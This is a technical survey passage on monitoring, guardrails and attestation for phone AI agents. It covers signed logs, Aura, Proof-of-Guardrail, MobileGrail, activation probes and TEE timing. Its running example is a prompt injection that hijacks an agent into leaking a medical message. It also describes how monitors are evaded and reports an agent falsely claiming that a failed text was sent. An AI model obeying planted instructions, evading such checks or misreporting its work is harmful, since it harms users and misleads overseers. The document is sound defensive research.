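A signature shows that nobody changed the record after the observer signed it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) sets out what else a verifier must be able to rely on. Its design separates four roles. The planner, which would be the agent's language model, can only propose an action. A gateway checks the proposal against a contract, meaning a policy with a named principal and a period of validity, and signs "allow" or "deny". An effector carries out allowed actions, and a recorder signs an entry for each event.

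The recorder chains the entries with a running hash, much as C-FLAT does for the blocks of a program, and signs each result. If an attacker deleted the entry for the forwarded message, every later hash would be wrong. Cutting off the end of the log is harder to detect, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. A bank should therefore ask for a signature over the latest hash together with a new nonce.

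Before issuing a certificate, the system checks that:

1. The execution began with a signed approval under a valid contract.
2. The gateway approved every action that had an effect, and its approval covered that action.
3. Nothing that the gateway denied had an effect.
4. The chain and the recorder's signatures are intact.
5. The inputs declared for each event match the ones saved for replay.

All five checks examine the log, so none can find an action that never entered it. Rhodes and Kang make this gap explicit in their security proof. If signatures and hashes are practically unbreakable, an attacker's chance of getting a misleading execution accepted is at most about

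ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here ε_tc is the chance that an action escaped the log, ε_dep is the chance that an action depended on an undeclared input, and ε_clock is the chance that the recorder's clock failed to run forward. Better cryptography doesn't reduce any of these.

Good engineering can reduce the first. In Rhodes and Kang's design, only the effector holds the credentials to act, and it must wait for the recorder's acknowledgement before acting. On a phone, the agent would lose its own permission to tap, send messages or pay, and a system service would log each action and then perform it for the agent. The agent's connection to a model in the cloud would also have to pass through this service, since the agent could leak the doctor's message over it without opening the messaging app.

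A prototype on a desktop PC added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. A minimal task that normally took 4.1 milliseconds took 65.9% longer, and a batch of 50 parallel tasks took 4.4% longer. A log of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes, but the saved inputs, such as documents the agent read, could take 10 to 100 times as much space. Even if a phone's TEE were several times slower, a user would hardly notice the delay in a task that takes a minute.

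The prototype rejected every tampered log and every action that bypassed the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each. Rhodes and Kang caution that these rejections follow from the design, so the trials confirm that the mechanism works but don't measure how well it resists a capable attacker.

### Aura, a design for phones

*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes Aura, a phone operating system with an observer of this kind. In Aura, a system agent interprets the user's request and assigns subtasks to app agents, which work inside separate apps. The agents exchange structured requests instead of tapping the screen. These requests pass through the Agent Kernel, a module protected by a TEE.

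The phone checks the hash of the Agent Kernel's code at startup. If the hash is wrong, the module does not load and no agent can run. The TEE can also attest to outsiders that the genuine module is running.

Aura suspends an agent whenever it makes a sensitive call, such as a payment, a request for contacts or location, a change to stored data, or a transmission over the network. The Agent Kernel can then apply several checks:

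- **Maximum permissions.** Each app agent has a signed identity card that lists everything it may ever request. A calculator can't ask for contacts, whatever the user's task.
- **Permitted servers.** The card also lists the internet domains that the app agent may contact, and Aura blocks all others.
- **Source of the data.** Aura labels anything from the web, other apps or the clipboard as tainted. If tainted data would become part of a sensitive call, the user has to approve it.
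- **Fit with the request.** A language model compares the call with what the user asked for, and either lets it through or asks the user.

The data check has the same weakness as strict data-flow tracing. It would stop the message to the unfamiliar number, but it would also interrupt the legitimate run, because the ticket's price comes from the rail app, so the user would have to approve the payment.

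The language model's check takes time, so Zou and colleagues add an optional faster mode. After one action of a given type has passed, Aura lets later actions of that type proceed immediately and checks them in the background. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the shortcut and alerts the user. This mode is better suited to reading a contact list repeatedly than to sending messages, which can't be undone. An attacker could wait until the agent had sent one harmless text and then have it forward the doctor's message. The data check could block this, but it is unclear from the design whether that check still applies in the faster mode.

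The Agent Kernel records the user's instructions, the system agent's plans, the app agents' replies and all sensitive calls in an encrypted database on the phone. For use in a dispute, it can export a signed digest of this log, such as the root of a Merkle tree. A Merkle tree hashes the log entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, remains. If the log has eight entries, the user can prove that it contains a particular entry by revealing that entry and three hashes.

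With a digest of this sort, the user could prove that the agent paid 34 pounds, but she would have to reveal the other seven entries to prove that they contained no forwarded message. Aura's digest identifies the log and the Agent Kernel that produced it, but contains no verdict on whether the agent followed its policy. A bank that wanted such a verdict would need the Agent Kernel to sign one too.

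### What Aura's tests measured

Zou and colleagues compared Aura with two versions of Doubao Mobile Assistant, ByteDance's commercial phone agent, on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench. They counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the harmful instruction.

| Result | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
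| Average time per low-risk task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Successful attacks in high-risk tasks | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |

The paper's abstract gives Doubao's attack rate as about 40%, but its introduction gives it as over 50%. The table supports the abstract. The higher figure fits the table only without the ten high-risk tasks that involve prompt injection, which leaves 19 of 35 (54.3%) and 18 of 35 (51.4%).

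Both versions of Doubao blocked all ten of those injection tasks. Aura couldn't improve on them there, so its whole advantage comes from the other 35 tasks, which concern ethics, offensive content, private information and bias. Many of these test whether an agent refuses to do something it shouldn't, with no attacker planting instructions. The overall fall from 40% to 4.4% is therefore poor evidence about hijacked agents.

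The comparison also changes several things at once. Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock app interfaces and Google's Gemini-3-Flash as its model, while Doubao worked through real screens. Aura's speed advantage comes largely from avoiding screenshots, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the Agent Kernel from that of the model or the simpler interfaces. They also don't measure the signed log or the TEE, so Aura's resource use on a real phone is unknown.

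### System calls, app functions or the screen

AEGIS observes system calls, and Aura observes structured calls to apps. To observe screen automation like Gemini's, a system would have to record the screen and the agent's taps.

| Where the observer sits | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System calls | Files, connections and amounts of data | The meaning of an action, and work done by another app |
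| App functions | The requested action, its details and its result | What happens inside the app, and apps without suitable functions |
| Screen and taps | Images and positions | The real effect of a tap |

System calls are hard for an agent to avoid, since a program can't open a file or a network connection without them. On Android, however, they reveal little about the forwarded message. The agent sends it through the messaging app, which normally encrypts the text before making the network calls. At the kernel level, only some data going to the messaging company's usual server is visible. AEGIS's probes could even miss the agent's request to the messaging app, because Android apps communicate through a mechanism called Binder, which uses a system call that is not one of the six AEGIS monitors.

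A screen recording shows the message in readable form, but another app can falsify what is on the screen. Zou and colleagues demonstrated this with a malicious helper app that could draw over other apps. While Doubao was checking Gmail, the helper displayed a "Network Lag Detected" notice that only the agent could see. Doubao tapped the "Refresh" button, and the helper could turn this tap into a hidden action, such as confirming a subscription. An accurate log of taps would still have recorded a harmless refresh.

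The agent's own account is no more reliable. When Zou and colleagues asked Doubao to send a text from a phone without a SIM card, the screen showed that sending had failed, but both versions of Doubao reported success. Some apps also block screenshots of sensitive screens, where evidence matters most, so the recording has gaps there.

App functions give the most useful record for the ticket. Besides the recipient and the text, the record can include the app's reply, such as "failed" if nothing was sent. The observer must still trust the app to carry out the function as described. Zou and colleagues also describe "contextual blindness", in which a harmless-looking request has a harmful effect because of something inside the app. "Post a comment agreeing with this" is fine under a holiday photo but not under a call for violence. Aura leaves that judgement to the app agent, which can see the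 post.

A practical phone design would probably combine these methods. It could require app functions for payments and messages, and allow screen automation for less risky steps. Kernel-level limits on the agent's network access would catch attempts to bypass both.

### Can fixed rules avoid a classifier's mistakes?

Li and colleagues argue that a stated policy avoids the false alarms and missed attacks of a classifier, a model trained to recognise suspicious behaviour. They have a point about missed attacks, because an attacker can keep rewriting the hidden line in an email until a classifier accepts it, but no rewriting will put an unfamiliar number on a list of approved recipients. Fixed rules also suit attestation because anyone who applies the same policy to the same record gets the same verdict.

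But an exact check only decides whether an action is allowed by the policy, and the user cares about whether it is what she wanted. Let A be the set of actions that the policy allows and W the set that the user wants. Two kinds of error remain even if the checking is perfect:

- Actions in A but not in W are missed attacks or mistakes.
- Actions in W but not in A are false alarms.

Suppose the user also asks her agent to text her sister the arrival time. Rules 1 and 3 must now allow the messaging app and one message to the sister. This time, the hidden line in the email is an instruction to put the doctor's message in that text. The agent does so, in a single message to the approved recipient, and buys a ticket for 34 pounds. The observer records everything correctly, the signatures are valid and the verdict is "compliant", though the user never wanted her sister to read about her health.

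Rhodes and Kang accept this limit. In their system, a contract that authorises a harmful action produces a valid certificate for it.

A stricter policy could allow the text to contain only a time. That would block the doctor's message, but also "18:42, platform 3, can you pick me up?", which the user might have wanted to send. Each such change makes the policy allow fewer unwanted actions but block more wanted ones, unless the new rule matches the user's wishes exactly.

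In a similar case from Aura's tests, a user asked the agent to forward a memo that contained a passcode, along with a note that the message must not include it. Doubao sent the passcode anyway. A rule about recipients would have allowed this, since the user had chosen the contact herself. Aura blocked the message because its language model compared the text with the note. The same model wrongly rejected a harmless operation in another task, so using it to judge content also introduced classification errors.

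### Who writes the policy

AEGIS lets users write a profile themselves, have a language model derive it from the task description, or start from a template. Few people would write formal rules before buying a train ticket. A template with blanks for the price limit and the company seems more realistic, although it would not cover unusual requests.

Having a language model write the policy brings back the risk of model errors, but the model needs to read only the user's request. If the phone locks the policy before the agent opens the inbox, the hidden line can't change it. Li and colleagues still want a human to review the rules when the stakes are high, but a phone user who has to review rules for every errand may start approving them without reading them.

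Some tasks can't have a complete policy in advance. If the user says "pay the invoice my plumber emailed me", the account number is in the email rather than in the request. The phone could allow payments to any account, including a fraudster's. It could take the number from the email, which an attacker may have written, or it could ask the user.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) suggests getting such facts from independent sources. The agent has no authority to carry out designated high-risk actions. It first declares the action it intends and receives a random identifier. It then collects signed statements from outside services, each with that identifier and an expiry time, and a fixed policy determines whether they are sufficient. For the invoice, the plumber's bank might confirm that the account is the plumber's. The agent can't forge this statement or reuse one from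 an earlier payment.

This would help with the invoice but probably not with the message to the sister. A text to a close relative is unlikely to count as high-risk, and no outside service knows whether the user wanted to share her diagnosis. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the method doesn't establish whether the declared action matches the person's real goal, and that an agent could still pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that are each legitimate.

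Another reason for the bank to care who wrote the policy is that an agent always complies with a policy that permits everything. A signed verdict is useful to the bank only if it identifies the policy and the bank considers that policy strict enough for the payment. For common tasks, the phone could send the hash of a published template, and the bank could keep a list of the templates it accepts. The text to the sister would need an extra rule, so the policy would no longer match any hash on the list.

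## Attesting that a safety monitor ran

A bank that relies on policies needs to recognise the policy for every errand, and one text to a sister was enough to prevent a match. The bank could instead recognise a guardrail, which is a rule set or model that judges an agent's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. The same guardrail can cover many errands because it compares each action with what the user asked for.

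An attested guardrail also moves the judging onto the phone, whereas AEGIS, by Li and colleagues, leaves it to a central verifier. The bank receives the guardrail's verdict and proof that the guardrail ran, and doesn't need the list of actions. The proof can't show that the guardrail's judgment is sound, so the bank needs some other reason to trust it.

### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a proof for people who use somebody else's agent online. A developer can advertise a guardrail and then skip it or weaken it, and users can't tell. The developer may also have good reason to keep the agent's prompts private. The system therefore has to prove that the guardrail ran without revealing the agent:

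1. The developer puts a published, open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls all pass through this wrapper.
2. A TEE loads the wrapper and records its hash, m.
3. The developer then loads the private agent. The TEE has already fixed m, so the agent's prompts don't affect it.
4. The user sends a request x, and the agent produces a response r under the guardrail's control.
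5. The TEE signs m together with d = Hash(x, r).
6. The user computes m from the open-source code and d from the conversation, compares both with the signed values, and checks the signature.

If the developer edits the guardrail, m changes, and if they swap the response, d changes. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with an altered guardrail, all 100 with an altered attestation and all 100 with an altered response.

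The prototype guarded OpenClaw, an open-source agent running as a Telegram chatbot with GPT-5.1 as its model. The TEE was an Amazon Nitro Enclave on a rented server, not a phone. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw could reach a language model only through a local proxy that applied the guardrail. A phone would similarly need to route all of the agent's actions through the guardrail.

A bank would want two changes. First, the signed hash would need to include the request and the bank's own nonce. In the Telegram version, the hash covers the response but not the request, so a "no" to one question could pass for the answer to another. Second, the bank would want proof of which weights produced the safety verdict. Llama Guard 3, the model that judged whether content was safe, ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a commercial service. The proof shows how the wrapper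 made that call but doesn't identify the weights.

### What the proof cost

Jin and colleagues timed two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki, a tool that checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Without a TEE | With the proof system | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's response, same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
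| Agent's response, same test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The paper's headline figure of 34% matches the average of the first two rows, but the average of all four is 30%. Jin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to encryption and network proxies in the enclave, so a guardrail that ran entirely on a phone would presumably avoid some of it.

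The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 machine that could run OpenClaw without a TEE. The difference reflects the size of the machines, because the enclave needs the larger one to keep a Linux kernel, the guardrail's software and all its dependencies in memory. Phone owners don't rent their hardware by the hour, but phones also have limited memory.

### Proof that a check ran is not proof of safety

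On ToxicChat, a set of conversations, some of them toxic, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.56 for detecting unsafe content. It missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. The developer could still have produced a valid proof that the monitor ran on every example it missed.

Jin and colleagues therefore insist that proof-of-guardrail is not "proof-of-safety" and that nobody should advertise it as such. The proof shows that a particular guardrail examined a response and let it through. To conclude that the response is safe, the user also has to assume that the guardrail lets through only safe responses. Only tests, not cryptography, can support that assumption, and these tests did not support it.

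A dishonest developer can also attack the guardrail deliberately. In Jin and colleagues' example, a financial news agent gets misleading advice past its own guardrail and presents it with a valid proof. Because the guardrail is open source, the developer can test attacks on a private copy, and so could whoever wrote the hidden line in the email. Keeping the guardrail secret would make this harder, but the bank would then have to trust someone's claim about what the guardrail's hash represents.

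The private agent could also interfere with the guardrail, because the TEE doesn't measure the agent. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might switch the guardrail off after the TEE has recorded m. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts into the enclave, not executable code. A phone agent with powerful tools would be safer if it ran in a different protected area from its guardrail.

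One proposed answer to the accuracy problem is to require proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice, based on shared benchmarks and deliberate attacks. A bank could keep a list of these guardrails. MobileGrail provides the best evidence so far on whether any guardrail small enough for a phone belongs on that list.

### MobileGrail's task state and two labels

In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained two guardrails, with about 2 billion and 1.6 billion weights, to judge a phone agent's actions before the phone performs them. Most earlier guardrails for phone agents send every screen, including those showing payments and medical records, to a large model in the cloud. MobileGrail is meant to keep these screens on the phone.

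At each step, it receives the user's request, the current screenshot with its text, the proposed action, and up to three previous screens and actions. That history is short. By the time the agent pays for a train ticket, the email with the arrival deadline may be ten steps back. MobileGrail therefore maintains a written task state, which it updates at every step. In the hijacked run, the state might contain:

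- **Authorised:** Buy one ticket for Friday with the saved card for less than 40 pounds, arriving by the time in the appointment email.
- **Unauthorised:** The email also contains an instruction to forward the doctor's message to an unfamiliar number.
- **Completed:** Paid the rail company 34 pounds.

The second entry records the planted instruction as evidence, which makes the model less likely to treat it later as part of the user's request. The third lets MobileGrail detect whether the agent tries to pay twice.

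Zhang and colleagues tested the state on 35 pairs of actions. In each pair the agent did the same thing, once with the user's permission and once without. A model with the full state judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, compared with 7 when the state lacked its authorised and unauthorised entries. This is strong evidence that a guardrail can't rely on how an action looks.

MobileGrail also outputs two verdicts. "Unsafe" applies to the action that causes the harm, such as tapping the button that sends the doctor's message. "Block" can apply earlier, starting with the first action that no legitimate reading of the request explains, such as selecting the unfamiliar number. Opening the messaging app is too early to block, because many legitimate tasks start that way. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier guardrails used a single label for both purposes, so they learned to treat steps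 like opening an app as violations.

Some buttons are ambiguous. "Send" may send the message or open a confirmation box, and a small model can't predict which will happen in every app. The scoring therefore accepts an "unsafe" verdict on such a button even if a confirmation box follows.

### Training on recorded effects

Zhang and colleagues built a test environment of 32 apps, of which 22 are imitations and 10 are real Android apps or system components with prepared data. The environment records what each action changes, so a label can depend on whether money moved and not only on whether a screen looked suspicious.

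To build the training set, language models generate attacks and an agent carries out the tasks. The environment's records show which step caused a violation. The set contains 21,605 steps from 2,239 runs, including harmless ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model given detailed instructions, wrote the verdicts, explanations and task states that the small models were trained to imitate.

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the timing. The model earned this reward for its decision to block or allow:

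- At the damaging action, +2 for blocking and −2 for allowing.
- Earlier in the period when blocking is justified, 0 for either choice.
- At any other step, +1 for allowing and −1 for blocking.

The zero score allowed the model to step in at any point before the damage. The model also received +1 or −1 for its "safe" or "unsafe" verdict, with no penalty for caution about ambiguous buttons.

### How much a pass is worth

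The team's own benchmark, MobileVeto, has 210 runs with violations. Each is paired with a legitimate run that performs the same operation. Nine of the 32 apps were absent from training.

| Guardrail | Violations intercepted | Premature interventions | Legitimate runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B with instructions only | 64.5% | 58.6% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail, imitation only | 71.4% | 11.0% | 14.3% |
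| MobileGrail, with reinforcement learning | 76.2% | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 13.4% | 7.6% |

Training reduced unnecessary interruptions far more than it improved detection. The original Qwen model caught nearly two-thirds of the violations, but it also interrupted three-quarters of the legitimate runs. The fully trained version did about as well on unfamiliar apps (76.0%) as on familiar ones (76.7%). It still allowed 20.3% of the damaging actions, and it apparently blocked another 3.5% while labelling them safe.

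Suppose 10 of every 1,000 ticket purchases are hijacked, with one violation each, and the bank accepts only tasks that MobileGrail doesn't block. At the benchmark's rates, about 2 of the 10 hijacked purchases would pass, along with 835 of the 990 honest ones. The share of hijacked purchases among those the bank accepts would fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400, but MobileGrail would also interrupt 155 honest customers to stop 8 attacks. Everyday errands would probably set off fewer false alarms, because every legitimate run in the benchmark was designed to resemble a violation. Attackers who rehearse would get more hijacked purchases through.

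Zhang and colleagues also ran MobileGrail live, guarding an agent based on the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.8 model, on the 110 tasks of GhostEI-Bench. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. When MobileGrail blocks the agent, it also gives feedback on what the agent did wrong, so the agent can return to the user's task. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that MobileGrail interrupts partway counts as partial. The agent's vulnerability rate, which counts both kinds of attack and leaves out tasks that failed for harmless reasons, fell from 34.2% to 26.6%. GPT-6-Luna, a stronger agent, had a rate of 11.8% with no guardrail, so a bank might gain more from a better agent than from a guarded weak one.

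### Nearly five seconds for every tap

Zhang and colleagues ran the device tests remotely on a Qualcomm reference phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite processor. The fastest version of the 2-billion-weight model, with 4-bit weights and short explanations, took a median of 4.70 seconds per action and used 3.67 gibibytes of memory. The smaller model used 1.10 gibibytes but took 5.64 seconds. The team did not report energy use, run MobileGrail in a TEE, or attest its verdicts.

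These speeds were measured on models trained only by imitation. The fast version intercepted 71.4% of violations and had a premature intervention rate of 6.6%, so the headline 76.2% and the 4.70 seconds come from different models. Reinforcement learning shouldn't change the speed much unless it makes the answers longer, but nobody has measured the fully trained model on a phone.

Nearly five seconds is comparable to the 5.11 seconds Gemini 3.8 Flash took over the network from the same device, but it is still slow for an agent that taps through an app. At the fast version's mean of 5.07 seconds, 30 taps would add about two and a half minutes to a ticket purchase. An agent that made the purchase with four function calls would wait about 20 seconds, although MobileGrail was trained to judge taps and would need retraining for function calls.

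### Probes and cascades

A cheaper monitor can reuse work that the agent's model has already done. A linear probe takes the activations that the model's layers produce for each token, multiplies them by learned weights and adds the results:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the weighted sum of the activations plus b into a probability. With activations (2, −1), weights (0.8, 0.3) and b = −1, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, and the probability is about 0.57. A real probe uses many thousands of activations.

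*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses probes to stop people extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-weight judge model needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

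A single odd token can produce a high score, so training averages the scores over 16 tokens. It also gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Otherwise the probe would learn to give high scores to the harmless openings of conversations that later became harmful.

In Anthropic's system, the probe screens all traffic and passes only what it scores as suspicious to a larger judge, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. Over a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5%. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal and used about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large judge on all traffic.

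Cunningham and colleagues also report that the new system uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation of classifiers. An earlier paper put that generation's overhead at 23% of Claude's compute. If that figure still applies, the new system adds roughly 0.8% to Claude's compute.

Hired attackers found one serious weakness in the system in about 198,000 attempts, but the test concerned conversations about weapons. In the hijacked ticket run, "forward this message" is an ordinary instruction, and a probe would have to detect that it came from an email instead of the user. The experiments don't show whether activations reliably reveal an instruction's source.

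### When a phone could use them

A phone can use a probe only if the agent's model runs on the phone, because the probe needs the model's activations. For Gemini's screen automation, Google would have to run the probe in its data centre, and the server would have to attest the result. Each model also needs its own probe. Compressing a model for phones changes its activations, so somebody would have to retest the probe on the compressed version.

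The probe and the model would both need protection. If the model ran in ordinary memory, a compromised Android system could send activations from an innocent text to the probe. Watermark checks of the model, as in AttestLLM, wouldn't reveal this, because they test the weights and not where the activations came from.

A cascade could save a lot of time on a phone. If a probe escalated 5.5% of actions to a judge as slow as MobileGrail, the judge would add an average of 0.055 × 5.07 = 0.28 seconds per action, or about 8 seconds for 30 taps. But the 5.5% comes from Anthropic's chat traffic, and the probe might escalate a far larger share of actions by an agent that handles payments and private messages.

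If an agent's model runs in the cloud, a fixed rule could replace the probe and send only payments, messages, deletions and permission changes to the judge. Aura's language-model validator similarly checks only sensitive calls.

MobileGrail would need changes to work this way, because it updates its task state at every step. If the phone first ran it when the agent tapped "Send", it would have no record of which number the user had authorised or what the email contained. The phone could save the earlier screens and have MobileGrail process them all at that point, but the user would have to wait while it did. The phone could instead run MobileGrail in the background to keep the state up to date, but that would use much of the processing time the cascade was supposed to save.

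### Running the monitor in protected memory

No published system appears to run an agent's guardrail inside a phone's TEE or protected virtual machine and attest the guardrail's verdicts. But researchers have run general language models there, with far less slowdown per token than AttestLLM's comparison suggested.

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights in TrustZone on an Orange Pi, a small computer with the same mix of Arm cores as AttestLLM's test machine. The secure world borrowed memory from the main operating system when needed, and shared the neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip that speeds up AI calculations. The models generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than without protection.

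TZ-LLM's main delay came at the start of a reply, because it had to load and decrypt the model's weights. For short prompts, the wait for the first token was several times longer than with an unprotected model already in memory. For longer prompts, including a set of phone automation tasks, the wait was only 8% to 21% longer. The results for longer prompts are more relevant to a guardrail that reads a screen before every tap, because its prompts are long.

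TZ-LLM is meant to stop phone owners and malware from stealing a company's model. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a bank needs. It also runs a model in TrustZone, and it signs a hash of each request together with a hash of the response, so that a remote party can check that the response is genuine. On a development board, it generated text 3.0% more slowly on average than an unprotected model.

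If the protected model were a guardrail, the request would contain the user's instructions, the screen and the proposed action, and the response would be "allow" or "block". The signature would then be a proof of guardrail made on the device. FlexServe supports Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, so it would need added support for MobileGrail's newer Qwen3.5 model and the part that reads screenshots.

A safety monitor could also run in a protected virtual machine. Wu and colleagues note that ASGARD, an earlier system, runs neural networks in one with direct access to the NPU. They argue that this uses more memory because the virtual machine needs its own operating system. MobileGrail would need that extra memory in addition to its 3.67 gibibytes.

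Work on whole agents is at an earlier stage. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a 2026 survey, finds that the evidence for TrustZone mostly concerns running models, not complete agents with tools. *AgenTEE* (2026) proposes isolating an agent's components with Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which prevents even the hypervisor from accessing protected programs. The design requires trusting about 27,000 lines of code instead of roughly 300,000 lines of hypervisor code. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mobile devices did not yet have hardware for this kind of confidential virtual machine.

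Even if the guardrail ran in protected memory, its inputs would come from outside. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised operating system can alter the data passing between an ordinary app and the protected model. A compromised Android could send the guardrail a harmless screen, obtain a genuine signature on "allow", and then perform a different action. The observer that captures the screen and the service that carries out the action would therefore need protection too.

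The task is easier if Android is intact and only the agent has been hijacked, because Android can block each step until the guardrail approves it. The bank could also refuse payments without a signed verdict. The messaging company would deliver the doctor's message without one, so only the phone could stop that message.

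## How often evidence must be made

A guardrail can check every tap an agent makes, but the bank must still decide how often it wants signed evidence. "Continuous" attestation can mean at least four schedules, and each misses different things.

### Four schedules

The simplest schedule is attestation on request, in which the bank sends a nonce when it wants evidence and the phone responds. If the response describes only the phone's present state, the bank misses anything that starts and ends between two requests. Malware may also evade requests deliberately. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) points out that the request arrives over an untrusted network, so malware can detect it and erase itself before the phone responds.

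The phone can instead produce evidence at fixed intervals. The bank still sees only snapshots, but the gap between them is never longer than the interval. An attacker who knows the schedule can start just after one check and finish before the next.

Evidence can also be made when the agent is about to take certain actions, such as paying, sending a message or deleting a file. This schedule misses any action that nobody thought to list as a trigger.

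Finally, an observer can keep an unbroken log of the agent's actions and sign it from time to time. Each signature covers the actions logged since the last one, so the bank misses only what the observer can't see. However, the bank doesn't learn of the latest actions until the next signature.

Suppose the hijacked agent forwards the doctor's message 70 seconds into the ticket purchase and pays the rail company at 200 seconds:

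| Schedule | Evidence made by the time of payment | Does it reveal the message? |
|---|---|---|
| On request, at payment | The phone's state at 200 seconds | No, the agent has left the messaging app |
| Every 60 seconds | The phone's state at 60, 120 and 180 seconds | Only if some trace remains at 120 seconds |
| Before messages and payments | Checks at 70 and 200 seconds | Yes, before the message leaves |
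| Log signed every 60 seconds | Every action up to 180 seconds | Yes, at 120 seconds, which is 50 seconds too late |

The fixed checks and the signed log use the same interval here. The log reveals the message because it contains a history, which the snapshots lack.

### The exposure window

Let T be the interval between checks and d the time it takes to produce, send and judge the evidence. If a violation starts u seconds after a check and is still visible at the next one, the bank learns of it after T − u + d seconds. For a violation that starts at a random moment, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T, so T − u averages T/2. This gives

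average delay = T/2 + d

maximum delay = T + d

The maximum is the exposure window. AEGIS's test results fit the formula, since the test attacks began halfway between reports and the detection delay was about half the reporting interval at every setting.

Now suppose a hijacked agent uploads the user's photos to a stranger at 100 kilobytes a second, and d is 2 seconds:

| Interval T | Average delay | Maximum delay | Most data lost |
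|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.3 megabytes |
| 1 minute | 32 seconds | 62 seconds | 6.2 megabytes |
| 10 minutes | 302 seconds | 602 seconds | 60.2 megabytes |

If each photo is 3 megabytes, the stranger gets about 20 photos with checks every ten minutes, two with checks every minute, and less than one with checks every second. Making evidence more often therefore works well against slow leaks, until d makes up most of the delay.

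Making evidence more often does little to protect a payment, which is over in one action. If the agent pays a fraudster 340 pounds, the loss is 340 pounds whether the bank finds out after three seconds or ten minutes. The check has to come before the payment. The interval between checks then no longer matters, but the user waits d seconds for the check before each payment.

The bank's only other option is to hold the payment for at least T + d seconds, until evidence covering the moment of payment arrives. This can work for bank transfers, which can often wait a minute, but not for messages, which the messaging company delivers immediately. Aura's optional faster mode has the same problem with actions the user can't undo, because it lets some actions through and checks them afterwards.

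The formula also assumes that the violation is still visible at the next check, but a snapshot can miss a short violation. If the violation lasts L seconds, and L is less than T, the chance that a check falls within it is L/T. For example, if checks run once a minute and a message takes two seconds to send, the chance that a check falls within those two seconds is 1 in 30.

### Time of check and time of use

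Security researchers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. The phone passes a check, and somebody relies on the result later.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues address malware that arrives, does its work and leaves before the device measures itself. They exclude changes made after the measurement, since attestation detects changes but does not prevent later ones.

For an agent, the time between the check and the action also matters. A guardrail might approve a payment of 34 pounds to a rail company, and a compromised app might then change the payee. To prevent this, the guardrail can sign a hash of the exact action. The service that makes the payment recomputes the hash just before paying and accepts each approval only once. Play Integrity's request hash protects a payment's details in a similar way.

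The gap can also last for months. Tsai (2026), in *Attestation News*, quotes the architecture documentation for Germany's national version of the EU's digital identity wallet. When the wallet receives a person's identity data, its server must confirm to the issuer that whatever controls the keys tied to that data meets set requirements for resisting attackers. Researchers may find a serious flaw in the user's model of phone after this check but before she shows her digital ID to a bank, and only a further check would take account of it.

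### ERASMUS: measure now, report later

Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, narrow the backward gap by separating measurement from reporting. A device measures its own memory on a schedule and stores the results, and the verifier collects them later. The record made at time t is

M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩

H(mem_t) is a hash of the memory. MAC_K is a message authentication code, which works much like a signature but uses a secret key K that the device and the verifier share. Only the protected measuring code can read K.

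The device can therefore keep its records in unprotected memory. Malware can delete or alter them, but it can't forge replacements. The verifier can determine when each record was due, so it treats a missing one as evidence against the device.

Detecting malware from timed records depends on a clock that software can't change. Otherwise malware could delete the record of its presence, set the clock back and leave. The device would then make a clean record for the same time.

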